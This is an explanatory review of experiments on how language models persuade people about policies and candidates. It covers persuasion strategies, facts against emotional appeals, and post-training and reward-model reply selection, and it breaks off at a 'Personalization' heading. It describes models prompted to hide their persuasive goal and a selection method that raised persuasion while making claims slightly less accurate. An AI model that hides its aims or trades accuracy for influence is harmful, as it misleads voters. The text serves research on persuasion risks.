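# What makes political arguments by language models persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

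## How AI political persuasion is measured

AI political persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people think about policies, parties or candidates. Most of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by repeatedly making such predictions. Developers then train it further, a step called post-training, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Users direct the finished model with a prompt, a written instruction that can be as short as "be as persuasive as you can".

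Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments to measure how far people's opinions move when a language model argues for a political position. In the largest of these, they found that models persuade most when they make many factual claims, and that the most persuasive settings also produce more inaccurate claims. The strength of that finding depends first on what the researchers counted as persuasion.

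### From ratings to a persuasive effect

In a typical experiment, participants rate their support for a policy statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). Researchers then randomly assign them to two groups. One group talks with a model prompted to argue for the statement, while the control group has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, measured in points on the 0 to 100 scale, which researchers usually call percentage points.

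Here is an invented example with eight people.

| Participant | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuasion | 20 | 38 | +18 |
| B | Persuasion | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| C | Persuasion | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| D | Persuasion | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| E | Control | 25 | 27 | +2 |
| F | Control | 45 | 46 | +1 |
| G | Control | 55 | 56 | +1 |
| H | Control | 75 | 79 | +4 |

The persuasion group ends at an average of 60 and the control group at 52, so the persuasive effect is 8 points. This is less than the persuasion group's 10-point rise because the control group also rose by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps as people reconsidered when answering the same question a second time.

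Random assignment lets researchers attribute a final difference between the two groups to the conversation, because with enough participants the groups will be alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else. Real groups never start exactly level, as these two do, and people's ratings differ by far more than the few points being measured. Researchers therefore recruit thousands of participants and adjust statistically for each person's first rating, which narrows the margin of error.

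Studies measure persuasion relative to a control group, but they differ in what that group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared recent models with skilled human persuaders, control participants chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covered American policies, they watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. A chat is the stricter control because it accounts for any effect of talking pleasantly with a machine for several minutes.

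Some researchers also compare the model with another form of persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared a chatbot with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in an experiment with 5,267 people, and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The chatbot could still have had an effect, since a model can shift opinion a good deal compared with no message and still do no better than an advertisement.

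### The UK levers study

Much of what is known about why some models persuade more than others comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. This paper, referred to here as the UK levers study, reports three online experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. The participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The headline figure of 76,977 participants is the sum of the three experiments, but many people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357.

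The three experiments used 19 models and 707 political statements. The models ranged from small open ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable available in May 2025. The first experiment mainly compared models of different sizes, the second tested ways of training a model to persuade, and the third focused on commercial models. The team chose ten of the statements from opinion polls by the firm YouGov, partly because initial support for them was moderate, which left room for ratings to rise or fall. One statement was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more, and another was that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. The team developed the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from stances that GPT-4o generated, then removed unclear and irrelevant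 ones by hand.

All three experiments followed the same procedure. Participants first passed a short writing test, which screened out people who typed nonsense, and read a consent form explaining that a conversation with an AI model might follow. The computer then picked a statement at random. Participants answered three questions about it on a 0 to 100 scale: whether they opposed or supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score and averaged the three, so answers of 40, 70 and 50 became 40, 30 and 50, for an average of 40. Participants also explained their view in their own words.

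Participants then talked with the model. Its prompt gave it a position to argue for and instructed it to strengthen agreement where the participant already agreed, and not to reveal that its goal was to persuade. Participants had reason to expect an AI, and they received an explanation of its goal at the end. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten. Participants earned their fixed fee after two turns, but the average persuasive conversation lasted about seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging, which seems fair, though these people had already started a paid survey.

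Most control participants also chatted with a model, but about dogs, cats, home or office work, paper or digital books, and iPhones or Android phones. In the first experiment, some read a non-political text instead. Everyone then answered the three questions again.

The design also randomized how the model argued. In the main comparison each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, with equal chances:

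- supplying facts and evidence (the information prompt, which came out ahead);
- drawing out the participant's views before arguing, a technique that campaigners call deep canvassing;
- telling stories;
- pointing to what other people think;
- appealing to the participant's moral values;
- arguing as in a parliamentary debate;
- mixing all of these freely;
- following no set strategy.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to strategies, so they could compare the strategies with one another just as they compared persuasion with no persuasion. They could do the same for the other features they randomized, such as the model and its training. This randomization is the study's main strength, because it provides stronger evidence about causes than separate experiments on separate models could.

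Dropout can bias these comparisons. If participants who were annoyed by the model leave before the second rating, the model will look more persuasive than it was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate varied between conditions. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their first opinion. The estimated effect of the most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, fell from 11.8 to 11.5 points, and the other main results also held.

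The sample is a weaker part of the study, because people who take surveys on Prolific are not representative of the country. Weighting the key analyses to match the census on age, sex and education changed the results little, but weights cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as how much someone enjoys arguing with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects among online survey workers closely tracked those in representative samples, and they conclude that the ranking of techniques should generalize better than the absolute size of the effects. The ranking is the safer result to rely on, especially because developers have since released much stronger models.

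### Conversation against a single message

In most early experiments, participants read a static message, a single persuasive text they could not reply to. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of that work, studies consistently found that models could write messages that shifted political views, but comparisons with human writers gave mixed results. GPT-4 was more persuasive than experts such as political consultants in one study, but Claude 3 Opus was no more persuasive than laypeople in another. Three studies tested whether targeting a message at its reader shifted opinion further, and none found a significant gain.

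OpenAI found similarly modest effects when it tested GPT-4o. The company reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Voice conversations with the model shifted participants' opinions 65% as much as conversations with another person.

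The 2024 review had suggested that dialogue might persuade more than static messages. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by having some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.94 points. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%. The second figure matches the numbers, but 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1, so the 41% is either an error or based on a baseline that the paper does not give. Conversation has a clear advantage in either case, though the researchers note that this contradicts some smaller recent experiments.

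The comparison shows that conversation is more persuasive than a short text, but the reason is less clear. A model can present far more argument in a nine-minute exchange than in 200 words, and it can also answer objections. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

The advantage of conversation over a static message also faded. One month after the first experiment, the team asked participants for their views again. The effect of the first conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, or 36% of its original size. In a second set of conversations, on a wider range of issues, it fell from 8.99 points to 3.75, or 42%. The claim that AI conversations change attitudes durably is based on these figures, and a shift of more than three points after a month is well above zero. By comparison, OpenAI had found an effect of only 0.8% a week after its voice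 conversations. But the static message kept a larger share of its effect, which fell from 6.05 points to 3.00. After a month, the gap between conversation (3.17) and message (3.00) was much too small to distinguish from chance. The extra persuasion from conversation seems to have been mostly short-lived, at least for this model and these ten issues.

Comparisons of this kind work within one study but are unreliable between studies. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), static messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, compared with roughly 9 points for a conversation with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the UK. This doesn't show that the messages were more persuasive than the conversations, because the policies, participants and procedures differed, and any of these can shift the result by several points.

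### What an effect of ten points means

Studies often report effects of around 10 points, meaning that the average rating ended 10 points higher than it would have without the persuasion. This doesn't mean that one person in ten changed their mind, because very different patterns can produce the same average. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, one person in ten may have moved from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed put, or 60% may have moved 25 points towards the model's position while 40% moved 12.5 points away from it. The effect on any one person remains unknown because researchers can't observe how someone who had the conversation would have answered without it.

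In the UK levers study, the effect averaged 9.4 points across all persuasive conditions, but 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the statement. Part of that difference is probably because people who already agreed had less room to rise on the scale, since someone who starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. Even so, the result rules out the possibility that the models only strengthened the views of people who already agreed.

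A shift in someone's rating does not necessarily change which side they take. In the invented example above, participant A moved furthest, from 20 to 38, but still opposes the policy, while participant B moved from 40 to 54 and now supports it. The number of people who cross the midpoint depends on how many started close to it, which the persuasive effect alone does not show. A 10-point shift might change few answers to a yes-or-no question on an issue where most people hold firm views, but it could reverse the majority where opinion clusters near the middle.

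A 10-point effect is good evidence that a model can change what people say they think about a policy, but poor evidence about how many votes would follow. Participants in the UK study rated single policies, while a voter weighs many policies along with parties, leaders and habit, and may stay at home on election day. Participants also gave their ratings minutes after the conversation, before the other side had a chance to reply. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that research in other fields has found that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond.

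## Evidence, emotion, stories and moral appeals compared

Most of the eight persuasion strategies in the UK levers study come from research on how people persuade each other. Randomly assigning them to models therefore also tested whether these strategies still work when a machine uses them.

### The eight strategies and their ranking

The information prompt told the model to present a lot of good evidence. The rationale is that opinions depend partly on what people believe to be true, so new and relevant facts should shift those opinions.

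The storytelling prompt called for personal experiences and a compelling narrative. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of persuasive techniques and the theories behind them, describes the usual explanation for why stories persuade, which is that someone absorbed in a story is less able to argue back. Psychologists call this transportation.

Moral reframing means presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. For example, a model might defend net zero to someone who cares most about national security as a way to stop depending on foreign gas. The norms prompt told the model to show that other people agree, especially people similar or important to the participant, on the theory that people take cues from those around them.

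Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens before arguing, comes from doorstep campaigns. In a 2016 field experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that it durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. The debate prompt used a mix of rhetorical devices found in transcripts of the House of Commons and House of Lords. The combined prompt described all of these strategies and left the model free to use any or none. The last prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

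Hackenburg and colleagues compared each strategy with the bare prompt. The information prompt's persuasive effect was 2.29 points larger than the bare prompt's (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), and the next-best strategy's was 1.37 points larger (0.92 to 1.81). The information prompt had an effect of 10.60 points against 8.34 for the bare prompt, or 27% more. (These two figures differ by 2.26 rather than 2.29 because the researchers averaged each one across experiments separately.) Moral reframing and deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than the bare prompt.

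The combined prompt was also less persuasive than the information prompt, even though it included the information strategy. Models that could choose freely among techniques evidently didn't settle on the most persuasive one.

One worry about this ranking is that each strategy had only one prompt, so the wording may have mattered as much as the strategy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* offers some reassurance. In its first experiment, the researchers compared an information prompt with prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. The information prompt raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for the random prompts. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings are spread.)

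The bare prompt, which just told a model to persuade, already achieved 8.34 points, so it accounted for most of the effect. Models use facts without special instructions, so responses to the bare prompt included them too. The ranking shows that extra emphasis on evidence helped these models, but it doesn't show how much of the 8.34 points depended on evidence.

### Taking the facts away

An experiment on voters came closer to answering that question. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), is referred to here as the voter study.

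Participants rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a model that advocated one of the two, with different instructions for talking to that candidate's supporters and opponents. Participants rated the candidates again afterwards. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

The American experiment had roughly 2,300 participants, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, and also varied whether the model talked about policy or personality. The Canadian experiment ran in the week before the April 2025 federal election. The Polish one, with more than 2,100 participants, ran in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. In both the Canadian and Polish experiments, researchers instructed some models not to use facts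 and evidence.

Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters in the United States 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. Science in Poland, a news service, reports that the effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the United States. Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

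| Country | Candidates | Increase in stated votes for each candidate, in percentage points | Change in the effect on candidate preference without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, Trump | 3.1, 2.2 | No such condition |
| Canada | Carney, Poilievre | 8.4, 9.8 | Fell by more than half |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 9.5, 6.3 | Fell by 78% |

The vote figures compare people who talked with a model arguing for one candidate with people who talked with a model arguing for the rival. Each gap therefore combines the effects of both models and is larger than it would be against a neutral control group. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris model raised stated votes for Harris by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it.

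Science in Poland reports that the models mostly relied on facts and data, even without being told to, and seldom used the tactics common in political campaigns. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* adds that evidence and discussion of policy were more compelling than talk about a candidate's personality. In the American experiment, however, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of discussing policy and discussing personality on stated vote choice.

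Avoiding facts also had a less consistent effect on stated votes than on preferences. In Canada, stated votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the standard pro-Poilievre model, but by only 2.5 points when the model avoided facts. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the researchers found no significant difference between the standard and fact-avoiding models. Sample size may explain this. The Polish study divided participants among two candidates and four versions of the prompt, which leaves only about 260 people in each combination if the groups were equal. A choice of candidate is also less sensitive to small shifts than a 0 to 100 scale.

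Even so, the drop in preference effects when models are banned from using facts fits the UK ranking. Models already use facts by default, so encouraging them to use more makes them only moderately more persuasive, while banning facts removes much of what they would otherwise say.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* objects that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, for example by leaving it unable to answer a simple question. Some of the 78% drop would then come from poorer conversation, and the figure would overstate how much facts contribute to persuasion.

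Other restrictions on the model may weaken its effect about as much as removing facts does, and the Polish turnout results hint at this. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard pro-Trzaskowski model raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. That effect was 3.6 points smaller without facts (not a statistically significant difference) and 5.2 points smaller without personalization. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to treat the 78% as a clean measurement.

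In experiments on conspiracy theories, a model tries to talk people out of a belief by presenting evidence against it, and researchers change other parts of the conversation to see whether they matter. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of such a conversation with GPT-4, the reduction in belief held up under most of the changes. David Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy research and the voter study, told the NZ Herald that a model prompted to correct people "without the niceties" worked just as well. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, belief also fell when people thought they were talking to a human.

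Politeness and the novelty of a machine therefore don't seem to explain the effect, so the evidence itself is a more likely cause. But the finding may not extend from conspiracy theories to politics. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, which evidence can directly contradict, whereas support for a tax or a candidate also depends on what someone values.

### The same prompt on newer models

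*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* also reports the most direct challenge to the UK ranking. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le gave newer models the same information prompt used in the UK levers study and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. Their experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 American participants and covered a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants.

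The information prompt showed no overall advantage over the plain prompt. In the first experiment, it raised the share of people taking the model's side on immigration by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.9 and 13.3 points, respectively. The second experiment had similar results.

The averages hide differences between models. The information prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. There is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the prompt helped Claude and Grok. Their gains were under one point in the first experiment, well within the margin of error, and about three points in the second, with much wider margins. The losses for the GPT models are surprising because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had benefited most from information prompting in the UK.

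To look for an explanation, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten tactics. GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for its calls to action, such as urging people to call their state representative. Calls to action also had the strongest association with attitude change, while citing sources and numbers had almost none. These associations do not establish causes, since a model may suggest phoning a politician only once the participant has started to agree. The information prompt may have displaced something useful that GPT-5 did with the plain prompt.

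The main evidence that facts persuade comes from overlapping teams, since Hause Lin and David Rand co-wrote both the UK levers study and the voter study. Chen, Kalla and Le are a separate group, which is one reason to give their result weight, although they tested only two issues, compared with 707 in the UK study. A reasonable reading is that evidence is a reliable way for models to persuade, but the benefit of telling a model to use more of it depends on what that model already does.

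### Why a more sophisticated approach may add little

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found even less difference between techniques. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. In both, GPT-4 argued against the participant's initial view in one of four ways:

- a generic message;
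- a message tailored to the participant's background and politics;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly;
- a six-turn motivational interview, a technique from counselling in which the model asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

The researchers expected the effects to grow in that order, because tailoring should make an argument more relevant and a conversation should make people think harder about it. One influential theory holds that this effort, which psychologists call elaboration, makes persuasion stronger and longer lasting.

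The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, contrary to the expected order. Significant effects across the experiments ranged from about 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest and had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration.

This result on tailoring is compatible with the UK levers study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they would have missed a gain that small.

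The disagreement over conversation is harder to resolve, because in the UK study conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a static message. But half of a 2.5 to 4 point effect is only 1.25 to 2 points, which is near the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

The content of the conversations could explain the rest. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of interaction, and they checked that the main arguments were much the same in every condition. If conversation persuades mainly because it lets a model present more argument, keeping the argument constant would remove much of conversation's advantage. However, they compared only one-sentence summaries, so the amount of supporting detail may have differed. The American conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most, compared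 with an average of nine minutes in the UK.

### Does a poor canvasser show that canvassing is weak?

Deep canvassing and motivational interviewing both rely on getting people to talk about their own views, and both worked poorly when language models used them. If facts are what persuade, this may be because both methods leave less room for facts. In the motivational interviews, GPT-4 supplied no new information or arguments. A model using deep canvassing does eventually argue, but it spends part of a conversation of about seven turns asking questions.

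The UK experiment tested the effect of instructing a model to use each technique, and a model can follow the instruction without reproducing what makes the technique work. The results therefore don't show that the techniques themselves are weak. Canvassers, for example, come to the door to listen and can talk honestly about their own lives, whereas a language model has no life to describe. This also puts it at a disadvantage in storytelling.

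The UK procedure may have put deep canvassing at a further disadvantage. Every participant explained their opinion in writing before the conversation began, so participants in all conditions had already done some of the reflection that canvassers try to prompt. The outcome also differed from that of Broockman and Kalla's doorstep experiment, which measured prejudice against a group of people. A technique that reduces prejudice may have little effect on views about facial recognition or housing.

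The evidence supports the narrower claim that current models gain little from techniques built around listening. To judge the techniques themselves, researchers would need to have people and models use the same technique on the same issue, with participants randomly assigned.

### Emotional appeals

None of the eight prompts in the UK levers study asked for a purely emotional appeal. Storytelling and moral reframing can stir emotions, but they don't always. The study therefore can't show whether appeals to fear, anger or compassion would have been more persuasive than facts.

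The second experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested emotional appeals more directly. One of its eight strategies, called emotional activation, used vivid imagery, the perspective of people affected and the language of injustice to evoke empathy and moral outrage. For each strategy, about 1,000 people talked with a model that used it. Participants rated what they had felt during the conversation, and their ratings suggest that the strategies broadly produced the intended reactions.

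Facts about the issue ranked at or near the top of the eight strategies for changing support for the petition. Effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies did not significantly change attitudes. This is reasonable evidence that the UK study did not miss a large advantage of emotional prompts over information. However, information ranked last for getting people to sign the petition.

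A single prompt also can't show how well emotional appeals work in general, because different emotions have different effects. Gong and colleagues note that fear leads people to seek protection, while anger leads them to judge more quickly and superficially. They also cite reviews in which frightening messages worked well when they came with a way to reduce the threat. A prompt that combines empathy with outrage tests neither fear nor hope. Emotion and evidence also often come together, as when a statistic about child poverty makes people angry.

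### Do people reject facts that threaten their identity?

The success of factual arguments is surprising if people defend their political beliefs as part of who they are. The theory of motivated reasoning holds that people look for reasons to reject unwelcome evidence, particularly when the belief it challenges ties them to a group. According to this theory, a strong argument might have no effect or even push someone further from the position it supports. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, explains that if conspiracy believers in some sense want to believe, it should be nearly impossible to change their minds with facts.

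The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues instead in *Persuasion in Parallel* that the same information moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction and by similar amounts. They may still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. Argyle and colleagues summarize this line of research as finding effects that are usually small but consistent and durable, and that depend on the message lacking strong cues about which group it comes from.

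The experiments with language models mostly support Coppock's view. In the UK levers study, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved towards it more than the average participant did. In the voter study, the models had a stronger effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. Supporters had less room to move, but the strong version of motivated reasoning predicts that opponents will stay put or move away, and on average they moved towards the candidate.

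These results don't rule out a weaker version. The psychologist Kerem Oktar argued in Nautilus that information alone should have little effect on beliefs that bind people to a family, religion or party. Many policy statements in the UK study have little to do with anyone's identity, so the choice of a president is a better test of his claim. The effect on American voters was about a third of the size of the effects in Canada and Poland. Partisan identity may explain the gap, but American voters may also have already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing facts that are new to voters.

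Coppock's condition about group cues may also help explain why chatbots succeed with facts. A list of facts rarely changes minds when a person recites it, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. People arguing about politics usually have a recognizable side, while a chatbot may not seem to have one. If this difference matters, a chatbot should be less persuasive when people think it is partisan, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports this effect.

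A chatbot can also find facts relevant to what the participant has just said. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". On that view, facts often fail to persuade in ordinary arguments because the speaker does not have the relevant ones.

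## Training a model to persuade

Unlike prompting, post-training changes the model itself. Developers routinely use it to improve skills such as mathematics. In the second and third experiments of the UK levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether it could also make models more persuasive. They tried two methods, both based on participants' conversations with models in the first experiment.

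### Imitating successful conversations

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to write what the persuader wrote in example conversations. To choose good examples, Hackenburg and colleagues first discarded conversations with the weakest models, which had been less persuasive on average than a static message from GPT-4o. They then predicted each remaining participant's final rating from their first rating, the issue and traits such as age, party and trust in AI. If the prediction was 50 and the participant ended at 70, the conversation scored +20. The team kept the quarter of conversations with the highest scores and used 9,270 of them for training.

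The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The training added 0.26 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.69), which is not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that the scores reflected the participants more than the conversations. The study's margins of error imply that final ratings varied by roughly 15 points around what people's first ratings would predict, while the best and worst persuasion strategies differed by only about 4 points on average. Many conversations must therefore have reached the top quarter because the participant was unusually easy to persuade or answered carelessly. Fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate every message in the chosen conversations, including the weak ones, and gives it no examples of unsuccessful conversations.

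### Choosing among candidate replies

The other method, which also used the failures, relied on a reward model. A reward model scores possible replies, in this case by how much they should change the participant's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. They cut each conversation into shorter versions, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained GPT-4o to predict from each version how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep the reward model from fitting quirks of the training data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how the participant would rate the conversation afterwards.

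The team then used the reward model for best-of-k selection. Whenever a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote k replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The team set k to 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

Here is an invented example with only four candidates. The participant opposes reaching net zero by 2050 and has just written that energy bills are already too high.

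| Candidate reply | Predicted rise in support by the end of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Asks which bills worry the participant most | 6 points |
| Mentions that many other people support the target | 8 points |
| Gives figures on how gas prices have pushed up bills | 13 points |
| Tells the story of a family that insulated its house | 9 points |

The participant receives the reply about gas prices. Without selection, the model would have sent one of these replies at random, with an average prediction of 9 points, so selection gains 4 predicted points. The real gain would be smaller because the predictions are imperfect. When the participant answers, the model writes new candidates and the process repeats. The persuading model's weights never change, so the team could use the method with commercial models that they could not fine-tune.

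Selecting replies with the reward model increased persuasion much more than imitation through fine-tuning did. Across the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline effect of 7.3. It also made the models' claims slightly less accurate, whereas fine-tuning made them more accurate. Adding fine-tuning to the reward model hardly increased persuasion further. The effect rose from 8.97 to 9.07 points for the smaller Llama and from 9.76 to 9.93 for the larger one.

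| Model | Experiment | Effect without reward model | Effect with reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Second | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Second | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Third | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Third | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

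The smaller Llama can run on a laptop, but with the reward model it was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose effect in the same experiment was 8.55 points. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

The experiment only partly supports that conclusion, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the team had trained through OpenAI's paid service. The small open model therefore matched GPT-4o with a large commercial model choosing its replies. The study doesn't show whether a small open reward model would choose replies equally well. Anyone copying the method would also need a large set of conversations with ratings from before and after each one.

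The researchers expect that a reward model would add more than theirs did if it could choose across persuasion strategies. At each turn, all the candidate replies used the same strategy, so their model could choose the best story or the best set of facts, but it could not choose between a story and facts. They set it up this way to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the prompt.

### Why commercial models gained less

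In the third experiment, the reward model increased the commercial models' persuasive effect by 0.80 points (0.33 to 1.26). In the second experiment, where far fewer participants talked with commercial models, the estimate was −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88). The average of the two, weighted by precision, is 0.63 points, about a quarter of the gain for the Llama models.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to gain from picking the best one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 candidates will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Selection therefore gains about 3.3 predicted points per turn when the standard deviation is 2 points, but only 0.8 when it is half a point. Generating more candidates makes little difference, since the best of 20 is only about 1.9 standard deviations above average.

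The Llama models may also have had more room for improvement. The researchers started from versions of Llama without chat training and fine-tuned them on 100,000 general conversations, which is probably much less fine-tuning than a commercial model receives. Some of the reward model's benefit may have come from filtering out poor replies that a commercial model would rarely write.

A comparison from the first experiment supports this explanation. The team tested two versions of Qwen1.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The version that the researchers lightly trained had an effect of 6.26 points, and the one that Alibaba trained for chat had an effect of 8.68. The difference of about 2.4 points is close to what the reward model added to Llama. Selection by a reward model may partly make up for missing chat training, in which case it would add less to a model that has already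 had plenty of it.

A third possibility is that commercial models were already close to the limit of how far a short conversation can move people. The table gives little support for this, because the two most persuasive commercial models gained the most, though the differences in gains are small enough to be due to chance.

### Larger models

Another way to improve a model is to make it larger and train it on more text. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. They compared 17 models that had not been post-trained to persuade. The largest had used more than 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

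Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 1.59 points in the persuasive effect (1.07 to 2.13). Among the open models that the team had trained for chat in the same way, the rise was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The second figure is better evidence about the effect of scale, because differences in post-training can't explain it.

Among models that developers had post-trained themselves, the rise was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Scale did not reliably predict persuasion in this group, but the interval includes an effect of 1.59 points. The group was small, and outsiders, mainly the research organization Epoch AI, estimated the scale of most of the commercial models. By these estimates, Grok-3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, but it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

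If the overall trend continued, a model with ten times the compute of current ones would gain 1.59 points, and one with a hundred times the compute would gain 3.19. These estimates may be too high, because the returns seem to shrink as models grow. In the first experiment, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights had effects of 5.24, 7.95 and 8.70 points. The middle model took about nine times the compute of the smallest and added 2.7 points, while the largest took about six times the compute of the middle one and added only 0.75. Three models are too few to establish that returns shrink, however, and a curve the team fitted to all the data did not predict significantly better than a straight line.

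### Two versions of GPT-4o

In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09) than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in scale and attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. The difference is larger than the 3.19 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

The 3.50 figure combines conversations with and without the reward model. Without the reward model, the difference was 3.15 points, about equal to the hundredfold forecast rather than above it. By either figure, less than eight months of updates to one product changed its persuasiveness by more than the team's own persuasion post-training did.

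The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions during the same weeks, so the version itself must have caused the difference. But OpenAI could have trained the newer version on different example conversations, rewarded different qualities in a reply, encouraged longer answers, or done all of these. The researchers could not observe OpenAI's training, and they only assumed that the two versions were equal in scale. Comparing transcripts would show how the newer version argued differently, but not which part of its training was responsible.

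To isolate the effect of one training step, researchers would have to train copies of a model that differ only in that step and randomly assign people to them. The team did this with Llama, so its results for fine-tuning and the reward model are better evidence about causes than the larger gap between the GPT-4o versions. The GPT-4o result is still important because OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, so persuasion could rise as a side effect of training for something else.

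### Personalization

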